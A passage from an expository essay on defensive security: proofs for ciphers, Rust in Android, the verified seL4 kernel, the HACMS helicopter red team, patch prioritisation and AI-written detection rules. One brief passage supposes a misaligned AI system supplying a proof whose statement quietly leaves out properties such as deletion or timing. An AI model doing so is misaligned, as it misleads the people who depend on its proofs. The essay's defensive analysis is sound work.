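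The word "every" matters most here because it includes programs nobody has written yet. For one simple cipher, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the clinic and a patient share a secret key, a string of random bits as long as the message, and use it only once. To encrypt, they flip each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leave it unchanged where the key has a 0. A four-bit message has 16 possible keys, all equally likely, and each produces a different encrypted message. Any particular encrypted message therefore has a probability of 1/16, whichever message the challenger picked. Seeing it reveals nothing about the coin toss, so the adversary's guess has exactly a 1/2 chance of being right. Its advantage is zero, whatever its strategy and however fast its computer.

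This cipher is impractical for most purposes because the key has to be as long as everything the clinic will ever send. Practical ciphers reuse a short key, often 128 bits long. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but one testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years. A definition of security that practical ciphers can meet therefore has to assume that the adversary's computing power is limited.

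The computer scientist Oded Goldreich thinks this is the only kind of limit that a designer can justify. Goldreich (2019) points out in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try attacks that the designer did not envision. An engineer might reasonably plan for a system's typical operating conditions, but an attacker will try to create untypical ones. It therefore makes little sense to assume that the attacker will follow any specific strategy.

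Goldreich's advice on choosing a definition resembles Ranum's advice on viruses. Goldreich recommends that the designer describe an ideal version of the system and require the real one to behave like it, because he considers listing every situation to avoid infeasible and error-prone. For the clinic's messages, the ideal might be a trustworthy courier who carries sealed letters and never loses one.

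Proofs about practical ciphers usually work by *reduction*. The cryptographer supposes that some adversary wins the game, then shows how a program could use that adversary to solve a well-known hard problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. If no feasible program can solve the problem, no such adversary can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the adversary works, so it covers every strategy.

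The weak point is the assumption that the problem is hard. Most of cryptography needs *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist. Goldreich notes that none exist if P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. His only justification for assuming that they exist is that hundreds or thousands of researchers believe it. Such beliefs can be wrong, and they may hold only for some types of computer. For example, a large enough quantum computer could factor huge numbers quickly.

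Researchers believe these problems are hard largely because skilled people have tried to solve them and failed. Cryptography therefore depends on attack skill, but specialists can supply it for everyone. The clinic's programmer needs to choose a reputable encryption library and keep the private key secret, but doesn't need to know how anyone tries to factor large numbers.

The cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes argued that the mathematician's method of theorem and proof is often of limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich (2006) replied that this was obviously and utterly wrong. Security proofs do have practical limits. A reduction might turn an adversary that needs T steps into a program that solves the hard problem in T² steps. If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof then shows only that breaking the cipher takes at least 2⁶⁴ steps, or about seven months at a trillion steps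 a second.

The game also leaves out some leaks, such as message length. It requires the two messages to be equally long because encryption does not usually hide length. If the clinic encrypts "HIV test" and "prescription renewal" without padding them to the same length, an eavesdropper may be able to tell them apart even though the cipher meets its definition. A programmer who doesn't know this technique will need a library that adds the padding or a rule that requires it.

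### Languages that prevent memory errors

Programmers can rule out a class of attacks by switching programming languages. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a surname and then copies in 30. C does not check the length, so the extra ten bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those ten bytes carefully may be able to change what the program does. A related mistake is to keep using memory after the program has released it for other purposes.

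A *memory-safe* language prevents these mistakes in ordinary code. Rust, for example, checks that each position in a list exists before the program uses it, and its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. The programmer does not need to know how an attacker could turn ten stray bytes into control of a phone, which can take great skill.

Google has been writing more and more of its Android operating system in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with a usual industry figure of 70%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a few years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share isn't lower just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

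Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if the true figure for Rust were a hundred times higher, it would still be one-fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

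The change to Rust did not slow Google's programmers down. Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and the company had to undo medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. So it is hard to argue that this protection made development worse in other ways, at least in new code.

The protection has a gap, because software that controls hardware has to manipulate memory directly. Rust lets programmers do this in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The one potential vulnerability was an overflow in a library for reading images. Google fixed it before release, and found that another general protection, Android's memory allocator, would have prevented anyone from exploiting it. The allocator puts forbidden zones around large pieces of memory, and a program that overflows into one crashes. Google is now developing training to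 teach programmers how to reason about whether unsafe code is sound. This mostly requires knowledge of the language and the program, and little skill in attacking.

In April 2026 an AI model found a more serious example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a new model from the AI company Anthropic on widely used software, including a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several customers share one physical computer while keeping them apart. The monitor's programmers had used a memory-safe language, but Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unsafe operation. A malicious customer could use the flaw to write into the memory of the host, the computer that all the customers share. Carlini and colleagues say it would be easy to crash the host this way, but the model failed to produce a working exploit that did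 more.

They did not name the program. On the same day, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, thanked Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, its open-source virtual machine monitor. The flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) fits the description, though neither company says it is the same one. The Firecracker flaw affected only users who had switched on an optional feature, and AWS says none of its own services were vulnerable.

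The flaw here was in unsafe code, where the programmer takes over responsibility for memory safety from the language, so memory safety had not let through an attack it should have stopped. But attackers can concentrate on that code, and defenders should too. To do so they need to know where the unsafe blocks are, which is knowledge of the system that they can get with a simple text search.

Anthropic also expects protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious to become considerably weaker, because language models can get through tedious work quickly. It expects protections that put up a hard barrier to remain important, which would favour defences that hold whatever method the attacker uses.

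Even perfect memory safety would leave most vulnerabilities in place. More than four-fifths of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds. Rust, like the placeholder, does not stop a patient from opening someone else's appointment. Mythos Preview also found errors in how widely used cryptography libraries implemented their algorithms.

### A kernel with a proof

Proving that a program does exactly what its designers specified can rule out many more kinds of mistake. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls every other program's access to memory and hardware, and a microkernel is one that does as little else as possible. The proofs cover about 10,000 lines of code, and a computer has checked them step by step.

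The main proof concerns *functional correctness*, meaning that the code behaves only as its specification describes. The code therefore has no buffer overflows or several other common programming errors. Nobody had to list the ways an attacker might exploit an overflow, because any program that overflowed would violate its specification.

Other proofs cover the separation between programs running on the kernel. Each program holds *capabilities*, each of which refers to a particular object and gives permission to use it in particular ways. A program without a capability to write to another's memory cannot write there, whatever sequence of requests it makes. The table gives four of the proved properties, with an example of what could still go wrong. It draws on the seL4 project's description of its proofs and on seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

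| Property | What the proof establishes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | The specification might allow something that users do not want |
| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code means | The processor might not work as its designers describe |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission | A hardware device with direct access to memory might overwrite the kernel |
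| Confidentiality | No program can learn another's data without permission | A program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes |

Not every version of the kernel has all four proofs. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, and leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

The project's record suggests that the proofs matter in practice. Since completing its functional correctness proof in 2009, the project has reported no defects of that kind in the verified code. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code. The people working on the verified and unverified code had similar standards, so careful programming alone probably does not explain the difference.

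### The attack on the helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that a professional red team compromised the original software within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

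Over the next few years, engineers rebuilt much of the software. The helicopter had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground, and a flight computer, which flew the aircraft. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into separate compartments. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a memory-safe language designed for such systems, and left the camera software in a compartment running ordinary Linux. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

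The red team then had six weeks to break in, and failed. DARPA next gave them access to the camera's compartment to see whether they could get out of it, and they couldn't. The engineers repeated the test in flight, with test pilots on board, and the attackers again failed to get out.

The result is meaningful because the attackers knew a great deal about the new design. Cofer and colleagues say the red team had all the design documents, source code and finished programs, as well as the results of the engineers' own analyses. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme at DARPA, adds that they took part in design meetings. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher says they could run their own code in the camera compartment with root access, or full administrative control. They therefore started with more knowledge of the system than almost any real attacker would have, and with access that a real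 attacker would first have to gain.

This is good evidence that the separation worked, but weaker evidence about the helicopter as a whole. Cofer and colleagues report that the team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts the engineers had rebuilt. The team's final report describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA writes that mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay in the camera's compartment, but the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs and on a correct configuration. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the link between those proofs and the security of the whole system was still an informal argument.

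The engineers had also put some attacks out of scope. They assumed that an authorised user could order the helicopter to do anything, including crash, so a thief with that user's credentials could too. They also assumed that an attacker could always jam the radio. Instead of trying to prevent this, they specified what the helicopter should do when it lost contact.

### What nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and timing is easy to miss. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor, and neither can read the other's memory. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program handles a secret, and the secret's value determines whether that program pushes the other's data out of the cache. When the other program next runs, it measures how long it takes to read its own data. A slow read means the data was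 pushed out, which reveals something about the secret.

A *side channel* is a leak through some physical effect of a computation, such as its timing. The confidentiality proof for seL4 doesn't cover timing, because its mathematical model of the processor leaves out how long operations take. A designer who had never heard of timing attacks could read that proof, find nothing wrong with it, and conclude that secrets were safe.

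The seL4 researchers knew about the gap and have been trying to close it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) says they want to enforce a rule that each part of the processor whose state could affect timing must either be divided between programs or be reset, in a fixed amount of time, before the next program runs. The Intel-type and Arm processors tested earlier had no way to reset some of these parts. The researchers now have an experimental processor with the features they need, but they have not finished the proof.

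Someone had to know about timing attacks to see the need for this rule, and Sison cites several by name. But the rule doesn't mention them. If the proof succeeds, it should also cover attacks that use the same parts of the processor in ways nobody has thought of. For that, the researchers need a complete account of the parts that affect timing, which is knowledge of the system.

Sison also describes a gap that has little to do with attacks. The kernel's manual describes in English what each request to the kernel does, and nobody has fully proved that the formal specification matches it. For example, a program can ask to wait for a signal from another program, but the existing proofs do not establish everything a programmer would expect to be true when the wait ends. Finding this gap took people who understood how programmers use the kernel, and an expert attacker might have been no better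 at it.

### Attack knowledge at design time

The HACMS engineers did use knowledge of attack techniques. Cofer and colleagues started from public catalogues of attack patterns and common weaknesses and turned them into general requirements, such as that the aircraft should carry out only well-formed commands from its ground station. The programmers could then work on meeting that requirement without remembering which attacks had suggested it.

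The project also used the red team's attack skill. The team acted as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the engineers could correct them in the next version. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the tests helped reveal assumptions that the researchers might have missed. The project might have reached the same design without a red team, but the paper offers no evidence that it would have.

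So these defences mostly shift the need for attack knowledge to an earlier stage and to fewer people. The designers of a memory-safe language need to know which mistakes let attackers in, and thousands of programmers then benefit without having to learn them. Even the designers need something narrower than "an attacker's understanding", because they have to know what sorts of thing can go wrong but not much about adversaries.

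This division of labour lets an AI system do a lot of defensive programming without learning much about attacks from the job. To rewrite a C program in Rust, the system has to understand what the program does. It might notice an overflow while doing this, but it doesn't have to work out how an attacker could exploit the overflow.

Trying to prove a program correct can also reveal how to attack it. AGREE, one of the tools Cofer and colleagues used, tries to prove that a design has a required property. When it cannot find a proof, it produces a counterexample, a situation in which the property fails. If the property is that the helicopter obeys only authorised commands, the counterexample may describe how to take control of the helicopter. An AI system doing this work could therefore discover serious weak points while trying to prove that there were none. These findings would lose most of their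 value to an attacker once the engineers corrected the design, but similar systems elsewhere might have the same flaw.

The main obstacle to using proofs more widely has been the labour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that verification projects took significant effort, and that this must fall before most developers can use the method. It also says that developers can now build systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing, but this is possible because others have already proved the kernel correct. Converting existing software also takes a lot of work. Engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code for the small drone on which DARPA first tried the method.

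AI systems could take over much of this work, since they can write both programs and proofs. The developer would not have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step. A misaligned AI system therefore could not get a false proof accepted just by making it long and confusing.

The developer would still have to read the statement that the AI system had proved. Suppose the system writes a new booking program for the clinic and supplies a correct proof that no patient can read another's record. The proof could pass every check even if any patient could delete another's appointment. Someone who knows how the clinic works would have a fair chance of noticing that omission. A person who had never heard of a timing attack would find it much harder to notice that the statement also leaves out timing.

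## Deciding what to protect first and recognising an attack

Few organisations can rebuild all their software in a safer language, let alone prove it correct. Most run programs with known flaws on more machines than anyone can watch, so they have to choose which flaws to fix first and which alarms to investigate. Knowledge of adversaries should be especially useful for these choices, because defenders who knew where attackers would strike could focus their limited time there.

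### A game with one guard

Suppose the clinic's technician can check one machine each night, and a check always stops an attack on that machine. Machine A holds the patient database, and an attack on it would cost the clinic $10,000 if it is unchecked. Machine B sends appointment reminders, and an attack on it would cost $4,000 if it is unchecked. The attacker will attack one of them tonight.

If the technician checks A every night, an attacker who works this out will strike B, and the clinic will lose 4. The technician can do better by choosing at random. If the probability of checking A is p, the expected loss is

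- 10(1 − p) if the attacker strikes A
- 4p if the attacker strikes B

Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 5/7. Both are then 20/7, or about 2.86. An attacker who switches between the machines does no better. Game theorists call this choice of p a *minimax* strategy because it minimises the maximum expected loss.

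To find this strategy, the technician needs system knowledge, namely what each machine is worth, but doesn't need to know who is attacking or what they prefer. The technician must also keep each night's choice secret. An attacker who could see it would always target the other machine, and the clinic's best option would then be to check A every night and risk losing 4.

Now suppose a threat intelligence company reports that this attacker strikes A only 20% of the time. The table gives the clinic's expected loss under four policies.

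| Technician's policy | Attacker always strikes A | Attacker always strikes B | Attacker strikes A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check A | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Always check B | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Check A with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |

If the company is right, the technician can cut the loss from 2.86 to 2 by checking B every night. If it is wrong, the loss could be 10. Assuming the attacker always strikes A if the company is wrong, checking B every night beats the minimax strategy only if the company is at least 89% likely to be right. Tossing a coin is a compromise that reduces the loss from bad intelligence but also gains less from good intelligence than checking B every night.

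The clinic also has a machine C, which holds the test copy of the database that the technician forgot to take offline. The technician never checks C, so an attacker who finds it can make the clinic lose 6, however the technician divides the nights between A and B. Once the technician knows about C, equalising the losses in the same way means checking A on about 61% of nights, C on 35% and B on 3%. The expected loss then falls from 6 to 3.87.

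So finding C saves the clinic 2.13, while correct intelligence about the attacker saved only 0.86. In this example, knowing one's own weak points is worth more than knowing the attacker's habits, but other numbers would reverse the order. If the company could tell the clinic that the attacker always strikes A, the technician could check A every night and the clinic would lose nothing, which would save 2.86. If an attack on C caused a loss of only 3, finding C would save just 0.07.

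A false belief about a weak point also does much less harm here than wrong intelligence. If the technician guards C and it turns out not to exist, the expected loss rises from 2.86 to 3.87, while relying on wrong intelligence can raise it to 10. The false belief could do nearly as much harm if the technician wildly overestimated C's value.

The game also understates the value of finding C, because a real technician would delete the test copy, which would bring the loss back to 2.86 without using any nights. A defender can often remove a weak point after finding it, but can only plan around an attacker's habits.

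The minimax strategy, however, is designed for an attacker who might do anything and may have studied the technician's routine. Criminals who attack thousands of organisations at once don't study one clinic that closely. Their habits are also easier to predict, which matters a great deal when defenders decide which patches to install first.

### Which flaws to patch first

Most publicly known vulnerabilities are listed in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By mid-2026 it had more than 318,000 entries, and attackers had used only a small share of them. The estimated share depends on what counts as evidence of exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, or about 0.6% of the catalogue, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.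 Empirical Security, a company that builds models to predict exploitation, trains them on more than 19,000 exploited vulnerabilities, or about 6%.

The number of known flaws is growing faster than the number that attackers use. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 for the security company VulnCheck, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published CVEs rose by 45%. AI systems have contributed to the rise in published flaws, but attackers do not seem unusually likely to exploit the flaws these systems find. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. That figure may rise, since evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

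Many organisations decide what to patch by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how hard it is to exploit and how much damage would follow. But severity doesn't measure how likely attackers are to use a flaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw scoring 9.8 in obscure software may be less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

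The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. It is free to use and learns from sources such as published attack code, malware activity and online discussion of vulnerabilities. Its developers use three measures to compare rules for choosing which flaws to fix. *Effort* is the share of all published flaws that a team following the rule would fix, *coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the team would fix, and *efficiency* is the share of the team's fixes that are for exploited flaws.

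Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the March 2025 version of EPSS with a rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or more for severity. The last row of the table comes from Empirical Security's *Performance*, which covers January to May 2026.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
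| Severity of 9 or more, in 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

For every 1,000 published flaws, a team following the first rule fixes 507, and attackers go on to exploit about 30 of those. With EPSS, the team fixes 60, and attackers go on to exploit about 28 of those. The team gets nearly the same protection for roughly an eighth of the work. Raising the severity threshold to 9 also saves work but misses most of the flaws that attackers use.

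Version 5 of EPSS followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* scores each version on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the same data, version 5 scored 0.633 and the old version 0.514, so version 5 would probably improve on the efficiency in the table.

The company also reports, from its own evaluation, an efficiency of 99.3% at about the same coverage for one of its paid models. The high figure probably also reflects how steady attackers' habits are. If they keep exploiting the same flaws from month to month, a model can do very well by recognising flaws that are already under attack, which is easier than predicting the next one.

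All this is knowledge of adversaries, and it seems worth much more here than in the guarding game. One reason is that a team choosing among thousands of flaws can waste nearly all its effort, far more than a technician with two machines could. Another is that criminals who reuse the same tools against everyone won't notice that one clinic patched its website first. Past exploitation would be a poorer guide to an attacker who had singled out the clinic and was looking for whatever it had left open.

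It is also an unusual sort of knowledge of adversaries, because nobody using the score has to know who the attackers are or how any attack works. CISA now has federal agencies work in a similar way. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is an order that sets the urgency of each patch by four questions:

1. Is the vulnerable machine exposed to the public?
2. Is the flaw on the list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities?
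3. Could an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

The answers to the last three questions draw on knowledge of adversaries and techniques, but the agencies can look them up because CISA publishes them for every CVE. The agencies have to answer the first question themselves, because CISA can't be sure which of their machines the public can reach. CISA (2026) therefore orders them to identify and tag every publicly exposed machine, and in some cases to check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, similarly recommend that Microsoft's customers combine the likelihood of exploitation with how exposed a system is and how far the damage could spread.

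The clinic could do the same in an afternoon, starting with a list of the software it runs. Poireault (2026) notes in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that programs for managing websites, such as WordPress, accounted for 163 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. If the clinic's website runs on such a program, the technician should probably install its updates first, and can do so without learning how any of the 163 attacks work.

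A ranking of published CVE entries comes too late to prevent the first attacks on some flaws. In the first half of 2026, about 23% of newly exploited vulnerabilities showed signs of exploitation by the day their CVE entry appeared. A ranking also helps only if organisations act on it, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that they are taking longer to patch flaws they know attackers are exploiting.

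Attack skill may help defenders judge the importance of a newly discovered flaw with no history of exploitation. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Mythos Preview assessed the severity of vulnerabilities better than earlier models and raised fewer false alarms. Epoch AI attributes the drop in false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which let it check that a suspected flaw was real. The internet company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both observed that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Seeing these combinations helped them choose which minor flaws to fix.

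A team without attack skill can fix every plausible flaw without testing whether anyone could exploit it, but the extra work grows with the number of flaws. Attack skill therefore seems to make prioritisation more efficient when nobody else has studied the flaws. This applies far more to a software company with ten thousand unexamined reports than to the clinic, which mostly chooses between patches for flaws that others have already assessed.

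### Signatures, anomalies and the base rate

Some attacks will get past any choice of patches, so defenders also need to recognise an intrusion under way. As with the clinic's intrusion alarm, they can look for known attack patterns, called *signatures*, or for anomalies. Anomaly detection needs no list of techniques and might catch an attack nobody has seen before, so it seems more attractive.

Attacks are hard to recognise because they are rare. Suppose a hospital's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of those events are hostile. Suppose also that an anomaly detector catches more of the hostile events than a signature detector does, but raises more false alarms.

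| | Anomaly detector | Signature detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile events it catches | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless events it flags | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| True alerts a day | 9 | 5 |
| False alerts a day | About 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.9% | 33% |

The last row is the number of true alerts divided by all alerts. At five minutes each, the anomaly detector's alerts would take about 84 hours a day to investigate, and the signature detector's would take an hour and a quarter. If the hospital has one person on duty, they will have to ignore most of the anomaly alerts, including most of the nine real ones.

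Because nearly all events are harmless, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. A perfect detection rate would add only one true alert a day, alongside a thousand false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave 100 false alerts and raise the chance that an alert is real to about 8%.

The comparison makes signatures look better than they are in one respect, because a signature detector will tend to miss the same new technique every time, whereas an anomaly detector has some chance of noticing it. This matters more if the ten events are separate attacks, since five intruders then get in unnoticed. If the events are steps in one intrusion, catching the five familiar steps is enough to discover it.

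Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers had published so much on anomaly detection with machine learning while network operators used so little of it. Their main explanation is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a detector of new attacks has no examples of what it is supposed to find.

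They add several practical reasons. Mistakes have worse consequences than in other uses of machine learning, since a shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm. Network traffic varies so much that unusual but harmless activity is common, and researchers have few realistic datasets for training or testing. They also describe a "semantic gap" between unusual and hostile activity. If two hundred record searches in an hour set off the clinic's alarm, someone still has to find out whether there is a harmless explanation, such as a delivery of flu vaccine that morning.

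Their remedy requires some of the knowledge that anomaly detection seemed to make unnecessary. They recommend a narrow target and a clear threat model, which means the designer must decide what kind of attack to look for and why it would look different from normal use. A narrower target also produces fewer false alerts. If the hospital applied the same detector only to the 10,000 daily events on its records server, it would get about ten false alerts instead of a thousand. The hospital needs knowledge of its system to choose that server, and a little knowledge of attackers' techniques, such as the fact that intruders often copy records in bulk, to decide what to look for there.

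Sommer and Paxson wrote before language models could read logs. An AI system that investigates alerts might now make a noisy detector practical. Suppose one examines each of the hospital's 1,009 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About eight true and ten false alerts would remain, so the hospital would catch more attacks than with signatures for a similar amount of staff time. These rates are invented, and would be hard to achieve if the AI system misjudged the same events as the detector. GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's defensive abilities, which makes it hard for a hospital to tell whether a product comes close to these rates.

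Another weakness of signatures is that attackers can often obtain them. GAO describes a June 2026 investigation that found attackers using several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. They could keep changing the code until the products missed it. An attacker can run these tests privately on a product that thousands of organisations use, but can't easily test against one hospital's pattern of normal work, because knowledge of that pattern is local to the hospital.

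### How much threat intelligence adds

Signatures require current information about attacks, which many organisations buy as threat intelligence feeds. A feed typically lists internet addresses, domain names or files that its provider has linked to attackers. Since providers are all watching the same internet, one might expect their feeds to overlap considerably.

Sources of threat intelligence mostly don't overlap. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files, and found that most entries appeared in only one feed. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading commercial providers. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups overlapped. When both listed the same indicator, one provider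 was on average about a month behind the other.

Suppose two providers each list 1,000 addresses belonging to one group, and 30 appear on both lists. If the lists were independent random samples, each provider would have found about 3% of the group's addresses, and the group would have about 33,000 in total. But the lists aren't random samples, because providers have different customers in different countries. They may see different parts of a group's activity, in which case the true total could be much smaller. Some entries may also be mistakes. A low overlap still makes it unlikely that either provider sees nearly everything, but it doesn't show exactly how much each one misses.

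Lists of exploited vulnerabilities are similarly incomplete. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. It runs real vulnerable machines to see who attacks them, and saw attackers exploit 61 of those flaws. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap, but it also depends on others' reports. It was first to report exploitation for 37 of the 495 flaws, and 79 different sources were first for at least one. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* shows 1,307 entries in one organisation's catalogue and 2,804 in another's.

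Customers may value threat intelligence for other reasons. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services, and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about missing attacks. A well-written account of how a gang operates, even one that lists out-of-date addresses, can help an analyst understand an alarm. Paying for that help is reasonable, but it makes sales of threat intelligence poor evidence that it stops many attacks.

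The type of information matters too. In a report on the hacking group APT41, the security company Mandiant gave the IP address from which the group attacked certain Citrix network devices in January 2020. It also reported that the group then ran a short command that could confirm the attack had worked and show the device's processor type. The group could change its address in minutes, but it would still have needed some way to check each device, so an alarm for such checks could have stayed useful for longer.

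### What ATT&CK coverage measures

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue organises this second type of information by technique. Many security teams colour in a chart of these techniques to show which ones their alarms cover, and may treat a fuller chart as a sign of better defence.

A chart like this can reveal gaps nobody had noticed. Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, cite an earlier finding that a collection of existing detection rules had at least one rule for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns, or 31%. A team relying on those rules could start with the patterns that have none. Like STRIDE, the catalogue prompts people to ask about things they might have forgotten.

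A coloured square is much weaker evidence that an alarm will sound. One technique in the catalogue is scheduling a task, which intruders use to make their program start again later. On Linux, they can do this with the "at" command or with another scheduler, cron. A team that writes a rule for "at" can colour in the square and still miss intruders who use cron. The rule might also raise so many false alarms that nobody reads them, or depend on a log that someone has switched off. The team has to try the technique to find out whether the rule works, as in a red-team exercise.

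The percentage also treats all techniques as equally important. The clinic doesn't own any large clusters of servers, so it doesn't need alarms for attacks on them. Ten rules that suit its own machines might protect it better than a hundred that cover most of the chart, but only somebody who knows those machines can choose the ten.

### AI systems that write detection rules

Turning a report about an attack into a working rule is slow work for people, and AI systems can now do some of it. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues built a system called AutoSigma, which writes rules in Sigma, a format that teams can convert for many different monitoring products. It works in four stages:

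1. It picks out the programs, flaws and techniques that a report mentions.
2. It fills in missing details from ATT&CK and a public database of vulnerabilities, and divides the attack into single steps.
3. For each step, it finds the most similar existing rule to use as a template.
4. One language model drafts the new rule and another criticises it, and they repeat this until the rule passes.

In tests on security blogs and reports about three well-known hacking groups, its rules were more often valid and relevant than those from an earlier system and from language models working alone. However, it can only use what somebody has written down, and Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues exclude new attacks that no document describes and insider attacks that never appeared in a report. If the clinic's former receptionist logs in with an account that nobody closed, no published report is likely to mention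 it, but the technician could catch the login by knowing that she left in March.

In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this work with realistic data. In an isolated part of the company's cloud, the Microsoft team carried out attacks based on 37 public reports and detection references, and recorded the logs. An agent then had to find the relevant report, explore the logs, and write a rule and a search that picked out the attack. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 65% based on the quality of the final detection and 35% on steps along the way.

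The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637. The average across all the models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where agents had to connect events from several logs. Much stronger models have appeared since March 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now, though the relative difficulty of the tasks may have changed less. Epoch AI found in June that this was the only one of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks that explicitly concerned defence, so there is far less public evidence about defensive skill than about attack.

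Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the five best models without the threat reports. The quality of the models' detections fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Total scores, on the same scale, fell by 0.08 to 0.15, but an eighth of the total was for finding the right report, which an agent without reports could not do. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the reports are essential for high-quality detection.

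The agents knew about attack techniques even without a full report. Each task told them in a sentence or two what to look for, such as commands sent to "at", they could look up techniques in ATT&CK, and they had learned about many attacks in training. The experiment shows that a full report adds little for a capable model that has a short description of the attack and access to the logs, not that a model can detect attacks without knowing about techniques. So a developer who wanted to keep that knowledge out of a rule-writing system could not do so just by withholding threat intelligence.

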